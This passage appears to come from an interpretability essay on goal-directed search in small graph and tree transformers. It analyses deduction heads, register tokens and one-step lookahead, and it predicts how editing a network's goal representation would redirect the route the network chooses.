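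The last criterion follows from the definition of a search module and limits how much of the computation the edit can supply. In the extreme case, researchers could compute the new route themselves and write each step into the final layer. The network would output a correct route to any goal they chose, but the search would have happened in the researchers' program.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use any mapping, however complicated, between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. One of their experiments reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a language task using models with random weights. A goal edit is therefore better evidence of search if it simply copies activations from one location than if it depends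 on a complicated transformation trained to produce the right routes.

A network that met all five criteria would be retargetable, but its algorithm might still not count as search in Oliver Sourbut's narrower sense, because working backward through a tree doesn't involve comparing alternatives.

### A redirection score

Edits often have partial effects, so a score is more informative than a pass or a fail. Let $LD$ be the logit of the old next step minus the logit of the new one. The redirection score is:

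$$R = \frac{LD_{edited} - LD_{old}}{LD_{new} - LD_{old}}$$

$LD_{old}$ comes from the ordinary run with the old goal, $LD_{new}$ from a run with the new goal in the prompt, and $LD_{edited}$ from the run with the goal edit. Zhang and Nanda normalise the effects of patches in the same way in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. A score of 0 means the edit had no effect on the difference, and a score of 1 means it had the same effect as changing the goal in the prompt. The score is below 0 if the edit moves the difference in the wrong direction, and above 1 if it moves the difference too far.

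Suppose the goal changes from F to C, so the next step should change from B to A. If $LD_{old} = 4$, $LD_{new} = -4$ and $LD_{edited} = 1$, then:

$$R = \frac{1 - 4}{-4 - 4} = \frac{-3}{-8} = 0.375$$

The edit has moved the network 37.5% of the way to the new goal, but the network still chooses B because B's logit is 1 higher than A's. The choice changes here once $R$ exceeds 0.5, but that threshold depends on how confident the network is about each goal. If $LD_{new}$ were only −1, the choice would not change until $R$ passed 0.8.

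An intermediate score can have several causes. Suppose the network holds two copies of the goal, and each adds 2 to the logit of the step it favours. With both copies set to F, B has a logit of 4 and A has 0. Editing one copy to C gives A and B a logit of 2 each, so the difference is 0 and $R$ is 0.5. An edit that only damaged the network and left both logits at 0 would also score 0.5, but it would not raise A's logit.

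The score is undefined when $LD_{new}$ equals $LD_{old}$, as it always does for the machine that ignores its goal. It is also uninformative at any fork where both goals require the same step. For example, the routes from S to C and D both begin with the step to A, so researchers who change the goal from C to D have to measure the effect at A, where the routes separate.

The score can be perfect even when a component ignores the goal. For example, a network might combine a search that adds 3 to the logit of the correct step with a fixed rule that adds 1 to the logit of B. For goal F, B's logit is 4 and A's is 0, so $LD_{old} = 4$. For goal C, A's logit is 3 and B's is 1, so $LD_{new} = -2$. An edit that fully redirects the search also gives −2, so $R$ is 1 even though the rule hasn't responded to the edit. The rule contributes equally to all three runs and cancels out of the score, so researchers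 have to look for components like this separately.

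## How does the transformer trained on trees find its path?

The tree transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied mostly finds its path by starting at the goal and climbing toward the root, one edge per layer. Its six layers allow a climb of at most five edges. For goals further away, it also uses partial paths that start from other nodes, and a rule that steers it away from leaves.

### The network and its training

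Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network, which has 1.2 million parameters, on 150,000 random trees and tested it on 15,000 it had not seen. It got the entire path right on 99.7% of them. The training set covered no more than about one in two trillion of the possible trees, so the network can't have memorised the answers.

The accuracy figure is less informative about long paths. A path of 13 edges uses 14 of the 16 nodes and leaves two for side branches, so there are at most two places to take a wrong turn. A network could do well on such trees without knowing the whole route.

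One of the prompts that Brinkmann and colleagues used as an example does require a distant decision:

`10→11, 12→10, 6→12, 3→2, 0→6, 4→3, 15→0, 14→4, 13→15, 8→14, 5→13, 7→8, 1→5, 9→7, 9→1 | 11 : 9`

The goal is 11 and the root is 9. The tree consists of two chains that separate at the root:

```
9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11
9 → 7 → 8 → 14 → 4 → 3 → 2
```

The network has only one real choice, between 1 and 7, but it has to make that choice nine edges from the goal.

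### Joining edges and copying the goal

At the second node of each edge, the attention head in the first layer attends to the previous token and copies the first node. For example, the position of "→11" then holds both 10 and 11. At positions after the goal, the head attends to the goal's position and copies the node there. The final position, where the network produces its next step, then holds the goal 11 as well as the current node 9.

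Both jobs depend on where tokens are in the prompt, which Brinkmann and colleagues could read from the head's weights by computing:

$$M = W_P W_{QK} W_P^{T}$$

Here $W_P$ contains the network's learned code for each position, and $W_{QK}$ contains the weights that determine which positions attend to which. The number in row $i$ and column $j$ of $M$ is how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$ based on position alone. The head can find the goal by position because every prompt has 15 edges, so the goal is always in the same place.

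The linear probes described earlier support this account, since they recovered both the edges and the goal after the first layer. Before that layer, the edge probe scored only 0.11 at the target positions.

### Climbing from the goal

From the second layer onward, the heads can act as *deduction heads*. A deduction head finds the edge that leads into the node the climb has reached and copies that edge's source. In the example, the final position holds 11 after the first layer. The head in layer 2 therefore attends to "→11", which also holds 10, and copies 10 to the final position. The head in layer 3 uses 10 to find "→10" and copies 12.

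If every head kept climbing, the final position would receive these nodes:

| Layer | Node copied to the final position | Edges above the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 |

A network with $L$ layers can climb at most $L-1$ edges this way, because the first layer copies edges and the goal instead of climbing. The climb stops early when the goal is close. For example, if the current node is four edges above the goal, the head in layer 6 doesn't act as a deduction head. Brinkmann and colleagues report that the network detects when it has climbed far enough, but they don't explain how.

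The network repeats the climb each time it outputs a node, so the limit applies to the distance from the current node to the goal, not to the length of the whole path. On the example tree, the first five steps take the network from node 9 to node 0, which is four edges from the goal and therefore within the limit.

Deduction heads resemble induction heads, which earlier research found in language models. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", an induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace". A deduction head works in the opposite direction, from the second item of a pair to the first.

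For the head in layer 2, Brinkmann and colleagues could again see the matching rule in the weights. In later layers, the MLPs between the heads made the weights too hard to analyze this way, so they relied on causal scrubbing. They hypothesized that the head in layer $\ell$ writes the node that is $\ell-1$ edges above the goal into the final position. For layer 3 on the example tree, they could replace the head's output with its output on any other tree where node 12 is also two edges above the goal.

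The swaps recovered close to 100% of the network's performance on paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the hypothesis still explained most of what the heads in the first four layers did. But swapping the outputs of the heads in layers 5 and 6 made the network confidently predict wrong nodes, so those two heads must do something else when the goal is far away.

A score near 100% isn't conclusive, because swapping the output of a head that the network doesn't use would also do no harm. Attention patterns on individual trees provide some of the missing evidence, showing the final position attending to one edge after another on the way up from the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues also replaced the last layers with a linear map trained to predict the next node, to get the network's best guess partway through the computation. They present the results for four trees, with paths of 5, 8, 10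 and 13 edges, as further evidence of climbing, but four trees are too few to show how reliably it happens.

### Register tokens and path merging

In the example, a five-edge climb ends at node 15, still four edges below the root. The network covers the remaining distance by climbing from other nodes at the same time. It does this at token positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, which carry no information about the tree, and the first node of each edge, which is redundant once the first layer has copied it. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions *register tokens*.

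In the first layer, each register token picks up a node as its starting point, or subgoal. The deduction heads in the next layers then climb from that node as they climb from the goal. Suppose that one register token starts from 6 and another from 13. After layer 4, three positions would hold these partial paths:

| Position | Partial path |
|---|---|
| Final position | 6 → 12 → 10 → 11 |
| First register token | 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 |
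| Second register token | 9 → 1 → 5 → 13 |

In the last two layers, the final position attends to the register tokens and merges partial paths that overlap. Here the first two paths share node 6 and the last two share node 13, so merging all three gives the complete route from 9 to 11, and the next step is 1. I chose these subgoals to make the paths fit neatly. In a real run, the paths may overlap more or leave gaps.

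The network's own choice of subgoals has little to do with the tree. Brinkmann and colleagues recorded which nodes the register tokens selected on 1,000 trees, counting a node as selected if it received more than 0.3 of the attention. Each register token had a favourite. For example, the one at position 36 selected node 6 most of the time. They traced these preferences to the head in the first layer:

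$$R = W_P W_{QK} W_E^{T}$$

This is the earlier formula with $W_E$, the learned codes for the tokens, in place of the second $W_P$. A large number in $R$ means that a particular position tends to attend to a particular node label. Since the labels are random, always starting from 6 is the same as starting from a random place in the tree.

A register token selects a different node from its usual one if the usual one hasn't appeared yet in the prompt or is a leaf. A leaf is never the source of an edge, so there is no source token for the head to attend to. Otherwise the selection doesn't depend on which subgoals would be useful, and it can't depend on the goal, which comes later in the prompt. The network relies on having enough register tokens that some of their partial paths happen to connect with the path traced upward from the goal.

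Two experiments tested whether the register tokens hold partial paths and whether the network uses them. In the first, Brinkmann and colleagues used the attention patterns to work out which partial path each register token should contain. They could do this because each head concentrates almost all its attention on one position at a time. They then trained a linear probe on 8,000 examples to recover that path from the activations after layer 4. On another 8,000 examples, the probe reached an F1 score of 92.82 out of 100.

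For the second, they patched the register tokens after layer 4 with activations from a different tree and measured the change in the logit difference. They tested decisions where the current node had more than one child, using ten runs of 1,000 samples each. The patch had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect at five, and a significant effect beyond five. This is what you would expect if the network needs register tokens only when the climb from the goal can't reach far enough. It also strengthens the evidence for the climb, because on short paths the network gets the right answer even when the register tokens contain partial paths from the wrong tree.

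The size of the effect on long paths is harder to interpret. A partial path from another tree could push the network toward wrong predictions, so the patch may do more damage than removing the register tokens' contribution would. The predictions on long paths also didn't depend entirely on the register tokens, and Brinkmann and colleagues attribute part of the remainder to a separate mechanism that uses information about the current node's children.

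### One-step lookahead

This mechanism, *one-step lookahead*, favours children of the current node that are not leaves. It operates through the heads in layers 5 and 6, which attend to every edge except those that start at the current node. The heads have three effects on the logits:

1. Each edge they attend to lowers the logit of its target node.
2. Each of these edges raises the logit of its source node.
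3. Each node already in the path lowers its own logit.

A small tree shows how these effects combine:

```
    1
   / \
  2   5
  |
  3
  |
  4
```

At node 1, the heads attend to 2→3 and 3→4 but skip 1→2 and 1→5. If every effect had a size of 1, the logits would change as follows:

| Node | As a target | As a source | Already in the path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
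| 3 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mechanism favours 2, which is the correct step if the goal is 4. If the goal is 5, 2 is the wrong step, but 5 is only one edge away, so the climb from the goal easily finds the correct step. When the goal is more than one edge away, avoiding leaves is always correct, because a leaf has no children. The rule is a guess only when both children have children of their own, as at the root of the larger example, where 1 and 7 each have one child and one-step lookahead cannot distinguish them.

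Long paths leave few nodes for side branches, so a wrong turn is more likely to lead directly to a leaf. Brinkmann and colleagues describe the rule as a pragmatic way to reduce errors in training. The rule helps most on paths that are too long for the climb.

They trained probes on the final position to recover the current node's children and whether those children were leaves. The F1 scores, out of 100, were:

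| Information | After layer 4 | After layer 5 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children of the current node | 0.00 | 47.88 | 98.20 |
| Which children are leaves | 0.00 | 49.71 | 95.76 |

The information appears in the same two layers whose heads, in the causal scrubbing tests, stopped behaving like deduction heads on long paths. Brinkmann and colleagues identified the three effects by calculating how much each token contributed to the logits through these heads.

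They then repeated the causal scrubbing experiment, this time swapping everything except what the last two heads read from the edges' target nodes and from the register tokens. This recovered most of the network's performance on paths of all lengths, which suggests that they had found the important inputs to the two heads. But since they didn't swap those inputs, the experiment didn't test what the heads do with them, and the evidence for the three effects comes mainly from the analysis of the logits.

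### One network and one edge order

Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on shuffled edge lists but analysed it only on prompts that list the edges in backward order, from those furthest from the root to those at the root, as in the example with goal 11. Their preliminary observations suggest that the mechanisms are similar for other orders, with small variations such as different register tokens.

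The order of the edges matters because the causal mask lets a register token climb only along edges that appear before it in the prompt. In backward order, the edge into a node always comes after the edges out of it, so only a register token near the end of the list can climb close to the root. In the example, a register token that started from 13 could reach the root only if it came after 9→1, the last edge in the list. With shuffled edges, the necessary edge may come earlier or later, so the same position may be more useful in one prompt than in another.

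The detailed evidence also comes from one trained network. Brinkmann and colleagues cite research by Ziqian Zhong and others showing that small changes in a network's settings and starting weights can lead it to learn a qualitatively different algorithm. Another tree transformer might therefore split the computation differently. Large language models might differ even more, since they don't receive separate tokens for the source and target of an edge.

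### Is climbing a tree from the goal search?

Brinkmann and colleagues describe the network as using a backward chaining algorithm. The term comes from symbolic AI, where it means reasoning from a conclusion back to facts that would establish it. Programs that do this often have to choose which rule to try. To prove that a street is wet, for example, a program might have one rule that derives this from rain and another that derives it from a burst pipe. It tries one rule and, if that fails, tries the other. As noted earlier, climbing a tree involves no such choice.

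The difference between searching forward and searching backward is clearest on a path-star graph, which has several chains leading out from a central start and a goal at the end of one. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, describe two ways to solve it. You can examine the paths from the start until you find the one that ends at the goal, or you can follow the only path back from the goal and reverse it. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) compares how many steps they take. With three chains of five edges each, exploring forward one chain at a time could take 15 steps, whereas working backward always takes five.

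Each backward step is close to looking up an entry in a list. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, construct a transformer with one layer and one head that writes out the path from the goal to the root, one node at a time. Its attention depends on a matrix $B$ with this property:

$$A^{T} B A = \alpha I$$

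The columns of $A$ are the codes for the nodes, and $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A node therefore has a matching score of $\alpha$ with itself and 0 with every other node. To find the parent of 11, the head compares 11 with the second node of every edge and copies the parent from the matching edge. If $\alpha$ is 10 and there are 15 edges, more than 99.9% of the attention goes to the correct edge. Yang and colleagues also prove that training can produce this rule and that it works on unseen trees. To output the path from root to goal, their network first writes the backward path and then reverses it. It needs a second head to track which stage it is in. The tree transformer cannot write intermediate steps before it answers, so it uses its layers to climb the tree instead.

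The whole procedure isn't trivial, even though each step is simple. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls the backward path trivial to learn on path-star graphs, but notes that each backward edge gives only local information, so a network that has to output the forward path must still combine the edges. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that transformers trained in the standard way could fail completely on these graphs, despite the easy backward solution. The tree transformer did learn to chain the steps, and it applies them to unfamiliar trees. This supports the claim by Brinkmann and colleagues that it does more than memorise patterns, though they don't claim that it can reason in general.

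Whether the climb counts as search depends on the definition. It has the right form for Wentworth's broad definition, at least for leaves up to five edges away, but not for Oliver Sourbut's narrower one, which requires comparing alternatives. I find the narrower definition more informative here because if a node had two parents, a deduction head would find two matching edges, and nothing in the mechanism Brinkmann and colleagues describe would follow both and keep the results separate. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that transformers trained on graphs where nodes can have several parents learn a different method, which builds up the set of reachable nodes for every node in parallel.

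Path merging comes closer to search in the narrow sense. The register tokens produce several partial paths, many of them useless for the current goal, and the last layers use the ones that connect. But a partial path either overlaps with the climb or doesn't, so the network doesn't need to estimate which of two candidates is more promising. One-step lookahead does rank the possible next steps, but by whether they are leaves, not by whether they lead to the goal. The network fits the description of a heuristic-chained planner. Its local steps are enough for short paths, but for long ones it also needs partial paths from arbitrary starting points and sometimes a guess.

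## How much of the tree transformer follows when its goal is changed?

Changing the goal gives the climb a new starting point, and on short paths this should redirect the whole route. But other parts of the network do the same thing for every goal. The register tokens build their partial paths before the goal appears in the prompt, and one-step lookahead favours children that are not leaves, whether or not they lead to the goal. Researchers have measured the effect of swapping the goal only in a simple case. The effects on long routes, of partial edits and of unfamiliar goals are mostly predicted from the mechanism.

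### Swapping the goal between two runs

Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Planning in Transformers*, swapped the goal in a tree transformer with six layers and one head per layer, the same shape as the one Brinkmann and colleagues later analysed. They ran it on two prompts with the same tree but different goals, nodes 4 and 11. Both paths start at node 8 and split at node 0, where one continues to 4 and the other to 11. They copied the residual stream at particular positions and layers from the goal-4 run into the goal-11 run, and measured how much this changed the logit difference between 4 and 11 at node 0.

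Patching the goal's position before the first layer had a large effect, but patching it after that layer had little. Patching the position of node 0, where the network was choosing its next step, had a very large effect. Sheshadri and colleagues plotted and described these effects but gave no numbers.

The large effect at the goal's position was bound to appear in any network that answers both prompts correctly. Before the first layer, the residual stream at position $G$ contains only the code for the token there and the code for the position:

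$$x_{G}^{0} = e_{\text{goal}} + p_{G}$$

The position is the same in both runs, so the patch only replaces the code for 11 with the code for 4. The network then receives exactly what it would have received from a prompt with goal 4, so the redirection score has to be 1. This result shows that the network's behaviour depends on its goal, but it doesn't show that the network has a search module, because a lookup table would pass the same test.

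The effect at node 0 is harder to interpret. Both runs have the same token at that position, so a patch there before the first layer would do nothing. A patch after the last layer would replace the answer in any network, because the logits come directly from that vector. Sheshadri and colleagues think the patch most likely changes intermediate steps of the climb. This is plausible, but their example can't show it, because nodes 4 and 11 are each one edge below node 0. Once the first layer has copied the goal to the final position, that position already holds the correct next node, so a network with no deduction heads could give the same result.

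Patching the goal's position after the first layer has little effect, because by then the path positions have their own copies of the goal and the network barely uses the original. Editing the goal in later layers therefore requires changing the copies.

### Which parts depend on the goal?

The evidence differs from one part of the mechanism to another. Some of it comes from experiments, and some follows from the causal mask.

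| Part of the network | What happens when the goal changes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the two nodes of each edge | Nothing | Causal mask |
| Copying the goal to path positions | They receive the new goal | Weights, probes and patching |
| Climb at the final position | It starts from the new goal | Causal scrubbing, for paths of up to five edges |
| Partial paths in the edge list | Nothing | Causal mask |
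| Choice of partial paths to merge | It should follow the new climb | Prediction |
| One-step lookahead | It still favours children that are not leaves | Analysis of the logits |

Where the climb stops probably depends on the goal too. In the attention patterns that Sheshadri and colleagues plotted, the position that has reached the goal attends to itself in the second layer, the position one edge short of the goal in the third, and the position two edges short in the fourth. Each position's climb seems to stop when it reaches that position's own node. The researchers suspect that the MLPs check for this, but they didn't test it.

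A new goal leaves the partial paths in the edge list unchanged, but it should change which ones the final position uses, since a partial path is useful only if it connects with the climb.

One register token may be an exception. Brinkmann and colleagues say the goal is at position 45 in the prompt, and one of their plotted examples has a register token there. The causal mask would allow that token to use the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues don't explain what the token does, but an experimenter who edits only the final position could miss any use it makes of the goal.

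The network from 2023 also collected information about the tree without using the goal. In one example with goal 4, the position of "→10" in the edge 14→10 attended to the edge 7→14, and in the next layer to 8→7, tracing the ancestors of node 10, which was not the goal. Sheshadri and colleagues compared two trees that differed by one edge. Patching the position of that edge had a very large effect on the logits, and so did patching the path positions just before the last layer. They suggest that the fifth layer's head moves the information from the edge list to the path positions. If so, information collected without the goal enters the plan near the end of the computation.

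One-step lookahead doesn't use the goal either, at least in the three effects on the logits that Brinkmann and colleagues identified. But the heads in layers 5 and 6 that perform it also help with the climb when the goal is close. Moving the goal further away can therefore change how much lookahead contributes, but not which children it favours.

Lookahead is a bigger obstacle to retargeting than the register tokens. It favours some routes for reasons unrelated to the goal, whereas the partial paths stored in the register tokens only describe the tree.

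### From a nearby goal to a distant one

Distance matters because the climb can only cover a limited number of edges. The following tree has 16 nodes, like the ones the network trained on, with letters instead of numbers:

```
r → a → b → c
        b → m
r → d → e → f → g → h → i → j
        e → k
            f → l
                g → n
                    h → o
```

Suppose the goal in the prompt changes from c, three edges below the root r, to j, seven edges below it. The first step should change from a to d. With goal c, the network climbs through b and reaches a in the third layer, so it finds the first step with layers left over.

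With goal j, the climb can use all six layers to reach e at most, and e is not a child of r. To choose d, the network also needs a register token to supply the information that d leads to e. Lookahead can't help, because a and d both have children.

The climb may not even reach e. In the causal scrubbing experiment, the heads in layers 5 and 6 stopped behaving like deduction heads on long paths. If that happens here too, the climb stops at g after layer 4, and the register tokens have to connect g to d.

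A register token can climb at most three edges by the end of layer 4, so its starting node determines whether it can fill the gap:

| Starting node | Partial path after layer 4 | Connects e to d | Connects g to d |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | r → d → e | Yes | No |
| f | r → d → e → f | Yes | No |
| g | d → e → f → g | Yes | Yes |
| h | e → f → g → h | No | No |

If the climb stops at g, a single register token can complete the connection only by starting from g. Two register tokens could also complete it together, for example by starting from f and h, because their partial paths overlap. The register token also has to come after the edge d→e in the prompt. That edge is the twelfth or thirteenth of 15 in the backward order that Brinkmann and colleagues analysed, so only register tokens near the end of the edge list could help.

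These starting nodes depend mostly on the labels, since each register token tends to select a particular label. They don't depend on whether the goal is c or j. A test that nobody seems to have published would keep the tree's shape and shuffle the labels. Shuffling should make no difference to a search module that treats labels as arbitrary names. In this network, it shouldn't matter when the goal is c, but when the goal is j, it could break the connection to j and change the first step from d to a. The network's 99.7% accuracy means such failures must be uncommon across the test set, but it doesn't show how accurate the network is on this particular kind of fork.

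The same tree can also show how redirection changes with distance. The lower branch has five leaves, at five different distances from r, and d is the correct first step for all of them. Researchers could start with goal c and change it to each leaf in turn:

| New goal | Edges from r | Highest node in a five-edge climb | What choosing d should require |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | 3 | r | The climb |
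| l | 4 | r | The climb |
| n | 5 | r | The climb |
| o | 6 | d | Probably register tokens as well |
| j | 7 | e | Register tokens as well |

The last column is a prediction, though it fits the patching results of Brinkmann and colleagues, who found that the register tokens had a significant effect only on paths of more than five edges. The uncertain case is o, because a full climb would reach d in the last layer, but the last two heads may no longer be climbing.

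If the network chose a even when an ordinary prompt gave j as the goal, an edit could score 1 by perfectly reproducing that wrong answer. Researchers should therefore report the redirection score alongside the logit difference on the ordinary prompt with the new goal.

No follow-up from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure goal edits in a path-finding transformer by distance or by layer. *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes a transformer that merges the edges 4→5 and 5→7 and identifies 5 as the next step toward its target. This resembles path merging, but tracing a run doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the target partway through the computation.

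### Where and when to edit the goal

A change to the prompt reaches every path position before any climb begins, but an edit inside the network may come too late. Suppose researchers can replace the goal c with k in the residual stream at the position of r without disturbing anything else there. Both goals are three edges away, so distance isn't a problem.

| Edit after layer | Nodes held before the edit | Nodes held after the edit | Nodes the climb adds next | Predicted step |
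|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | k | e, d | d |
| 2 | c, b | k, b | a | a |
| 3 | c, b, a | k, b, a | None below r | a |

Replacing the goal, c, should work after the first layer because the head in layer 2 uses c to find the goal's parent, b. After the second layer, the climb continues from b, so replacing c no longer affects it. The old goal's ancestors stay in the residual stream and lead the network to a. If the mechanism works as described, the network starts only one step of the climb from the goal, and a simple edit at the final position has to come between the first and second layers.

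A later patch could still work if it replaced the entire residual stream at that position. Copying the stream after layer 3 from a run with goal k would bring in k, e and d. The network would output d, but the patch would have supplied that answer along with the goal.

The backward-path network that Yang and colleagues construct should have a similar limit, though it writes out its intermediate steps. It looks up the parent of the last node it wrote, so once it has written b, the parent of c, changing the goal from c to k should not affect the rest of the climb.

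The timing of an edit may matter in language models too. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to navigate a grid and trained probes on its activations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Before the model reasoned about its move, its activations held a rough map that included its own position and the goal's. After the reasoning, they held less information about the map and more about the next action. Editing the goal's location might therefore work better before the reasoning than after it, but probes alone can't show this.

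Each path position in the tree transformer copies the goal from the prompt separately. If researchers edit only the copy at r, the network should output d, but the next path position will still copy c from the prompt. To keep the network moving toward k, researchers would have to repeat the edit at every step or change what all the path positions read.

A large language model seems to consult its goal in a similar way. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a 64-layer model, as it wrote code for several tasks listed in a prompt. The model's internal representation of the current task persisted for well over 30 tokens, but it became readable as a description of the task only after about layer 40. Passing it from one token to a later one uses up a layer, so the remaining 24 layers were too few to pass it from token to token for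 that long. The researchers propose that the model frequently rereads the task description and compares it with the code written so far.

To test this, they used pairs of prompts that shared two completed tasks but differed in the third. When the model was about to start the third task, they replaced the internal values that 250 attention heads read from the task description with those from the other prompt, and kept the substitution in place for every later token. The model wrote code for the other prompt's task about 94% of the time, even when the two prompts used different programming languages. This is stronger evidence than changing the prompt would give, because the remaining heads could still read the original description. It also suggests that an edit can last if it controls the place where the model keeps rereading its goal.

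The edit had to cover many heads, though. In a separate experiment, Sen Sharma and colleagues prevented 122 of the most important heads from reading the task, and performance stayed largely intact because the model could use other heads. Performance dropped sharply when they blocked 250. The tree transformer has only one head per layer, so it has fewer alternative routes for the goal, but it still copies the goal again at each path position.

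### How one edited step can look like a new plan

An edit that lasts only one step can produce a misleading success. Suppose the edit at r changes the goal from c to j, the register tokens make the necessary connection, and the network outputs d. On the next run the goal is c again, but c is not below d. This never happened in training, where the goal was always somewhere below the current node. The climb from c passes through b and a to r without reaching a child of d, so it doesn't indicate which node the network should output next.

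Lookahead could still take the network all the way to j. The only child of d is e. After that, every fork on the way to j has one child that is a leaf and one that isn't: k and f, then l and g, then n and h, then o and i. Lookahead favours the non-leaf children f, g, h and i, and the only child of i is j. The whole path would be correct even though the edit affected only the first step.

Changing the goal to k avoids this problem. Repeating the edit at every step should produce r–d–e–k. If only the first step is edited, lookahead should favour f over k at node e and produce r–d–e–f. Both predictions assume that the leftover climb from c doesn't push the network toward an unconnected node. It might, because the network never had to deal with an unreachable goal in training.

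The direction of the edges also limits when a change of goal can succeed. If the network has already moved from r to a, no edit can give it a valid path to k, because there is no edge back up to r. An experiment therefore has to change the goal at or before the fork where the two routes separate, since even a perfect planner would fail after that point.

### A goal that is not a leaf

The tree transformer was trained only on leaf goals, and Yang and colleagues also use leaves as goals in their theoretical work. A node partway up the tree is therefore a simple example of an untrained goal. Its label wouldn't be new, since labels are random and any number could have been the goal in some training tree, but no training goal had children.

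In the example tree, f is three edges below r, and the network should reach it if the mechanism works as described. After the first layer, the final position holds f, and the next two heads copy e and d. The children of f shouldn't interfere, because deduction heads attend to the edge that leads into f, and there is only one. Lookahead should help, since f and every node on the way to it have children. When the goal is a leaf, "avoid leaves" is wrong at the last step whenever the choice is between the goal and a node with children.

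Path merging is less predictable. Register tokens avoid starting at leaves and only move up the tree, so in training their partial paths could never contain the goal. With f as the goal, a register token that starts from h would hold e → f → g → h, which contains the goal and two nodes below it. Merging this path with the climb would bring g and h into the plan. That may be harmless at r, d and e, because neither g nor h is a child of any of them, but training never required the network to ignore nodes below the goal.

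The network may also fail to stop at f. Every training path ended at a node that was both the goal and a leaf, so "stop at the goal" and "stop at a leaf" fit the training data equally well. If the program kept running the network after it reached f, lookahead would favour continuing to g. Researchers should record separately whether the network reaches f and whether it continues past f.

They could first put f in an ordinary prompt, which requires no access to the activations. If the network reaches f, they could then put c in the prompt and write f into the copies at the path positions. A failure with the ordinary prompt would mean the planner itself doesn't extend to goals with children, even though the climb needs no extra step to reach them.

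## Do other graph and maze transformers have a goal that can be edited?

Other graph and maze transformers also receive a goal in the prompt, and some of them probably copy it to places where researchers could edit it, but nobody appears to have published such an edit. Most experiments have looked at how these networks represent the map, though they also give some idea of where the goal enters the computation and how much the network computes without it.

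### Graphs with several routes

Alongside their tree transformer, Sheshadri and colleagues trained another network to find shortest paths in strongly connected graphs, where every node has a path to every other node. It has six layers with four heads each. Working backward is harder in these graphs because several edges can lead into the same node. A small example has six edges:

`S→A, A→G, S→B, B→C, C→G, G→S`

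A backward search for a route from S to G first finds two nodes that lead to G, A and C, and has to follow both. One step further back, the search reaches S from A and B from C, so the shortest route goes through A. A network that followed only C would take the longer route through B.

The attention patterns begin much as they do in the tree network. One head copies the goal to the path positions, and heads in the next two layers trace edges back from the goal. Other heads join edges in both directions without using the goal, so the edge B→C can attend to both A→B and C→D.

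Sheshadri and colleagues swapped goals only in the tree network, so the evidence here consists of attention patterns. These patterns show where a head attends, but not whether the answer depends on that attention. They also don't show how the network keeps two partial routes separate or picks the shorter one.

Strongly connected graphs would be better than trees for testing a goal edit. They have no leaves, so a rule like "avoid leaves" can't produce the right route by accident. Every goal also remains reachable, so researchers could change the goal partway along a route. In the example, if the goal changed from G to A when the network was at B, a good planner would continue through C, G and S to A.

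### Does a reachability map need the goal?

Abulhair Saparov and colleagues, in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, studied directed graphs without cycles, where a node can have several parents. Their six-layer network receives a graph, a start and a goal, and outputs the next node on any path to the goal. They concluded that it learns a path-merging algorithm, in which each node's token stores the set of nodes reachable from it. In each layer, a node $v$ picks a node $u$ at the edge of its own set and adds everything reachable from $u$:

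$$R^{\ell+1}(v) = R^{\ell}(v) \cup R^{\ell}(u), \qquad u \in R^{\ell}(v)$$

On a chain of nodes numbered 1 to 9, the sets could grow like this:

| After layer | Reachable from 1 | Reachable from 3 | Reachable from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 3–5 | 5–7 |
| 3 | 1–5 | 3–7 | 5–9 |
| 4 | 1–9 | 3–9 | 5–9 |

The distance covered can double with every layer, whereas the tree transformer climbs one edge per layer. The trained network doesn't always merge the largest sets available, probably because it has more layers than it needs.

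To find this algorithm, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights one at a time to see which affected the answer, then used activation patching to learn what information each important step relied on. They repeated this on 2,000 unseen graphs. Path merging explained almost all the examples, and the method did not find it in an untrained network. They acknowledge that the trained network may use other algorithms or heuristics alongside path merging.

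Nothing in the algorithm requires the goal until the end. Once every node has its set, the network only has to choose a child of the start whose set contains the goal:

$$\text{next} \in \{u : \text{start} \to u,\ \text{goal} \in R(u)\}$$

This doesn't prove that the trained network builds its sets without the goal. The network has no causal mask, so the tokens in the edge list can attend to the goal from the first layer. The analysis also keeps only the steps that contribute to the answer on a particular input, so it can't show that the network performs the same computation at nodes that don't matter for that goal. Running the network on the same graph with two different goals and comparing the sets would be a more direct test.

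If the sets turned out to be the same, a late goal edit might work by changing only which node the network looks for in the finished sets. In the tree transformer, by contrast, an edit after the second layer is too late because the climb has already left the goal. However, path merging can also run backward, with each node storing the nodes that lead to it. If the network copied the old goal's set early and kept extending it, a late change to the goal's label would leave that set in place.

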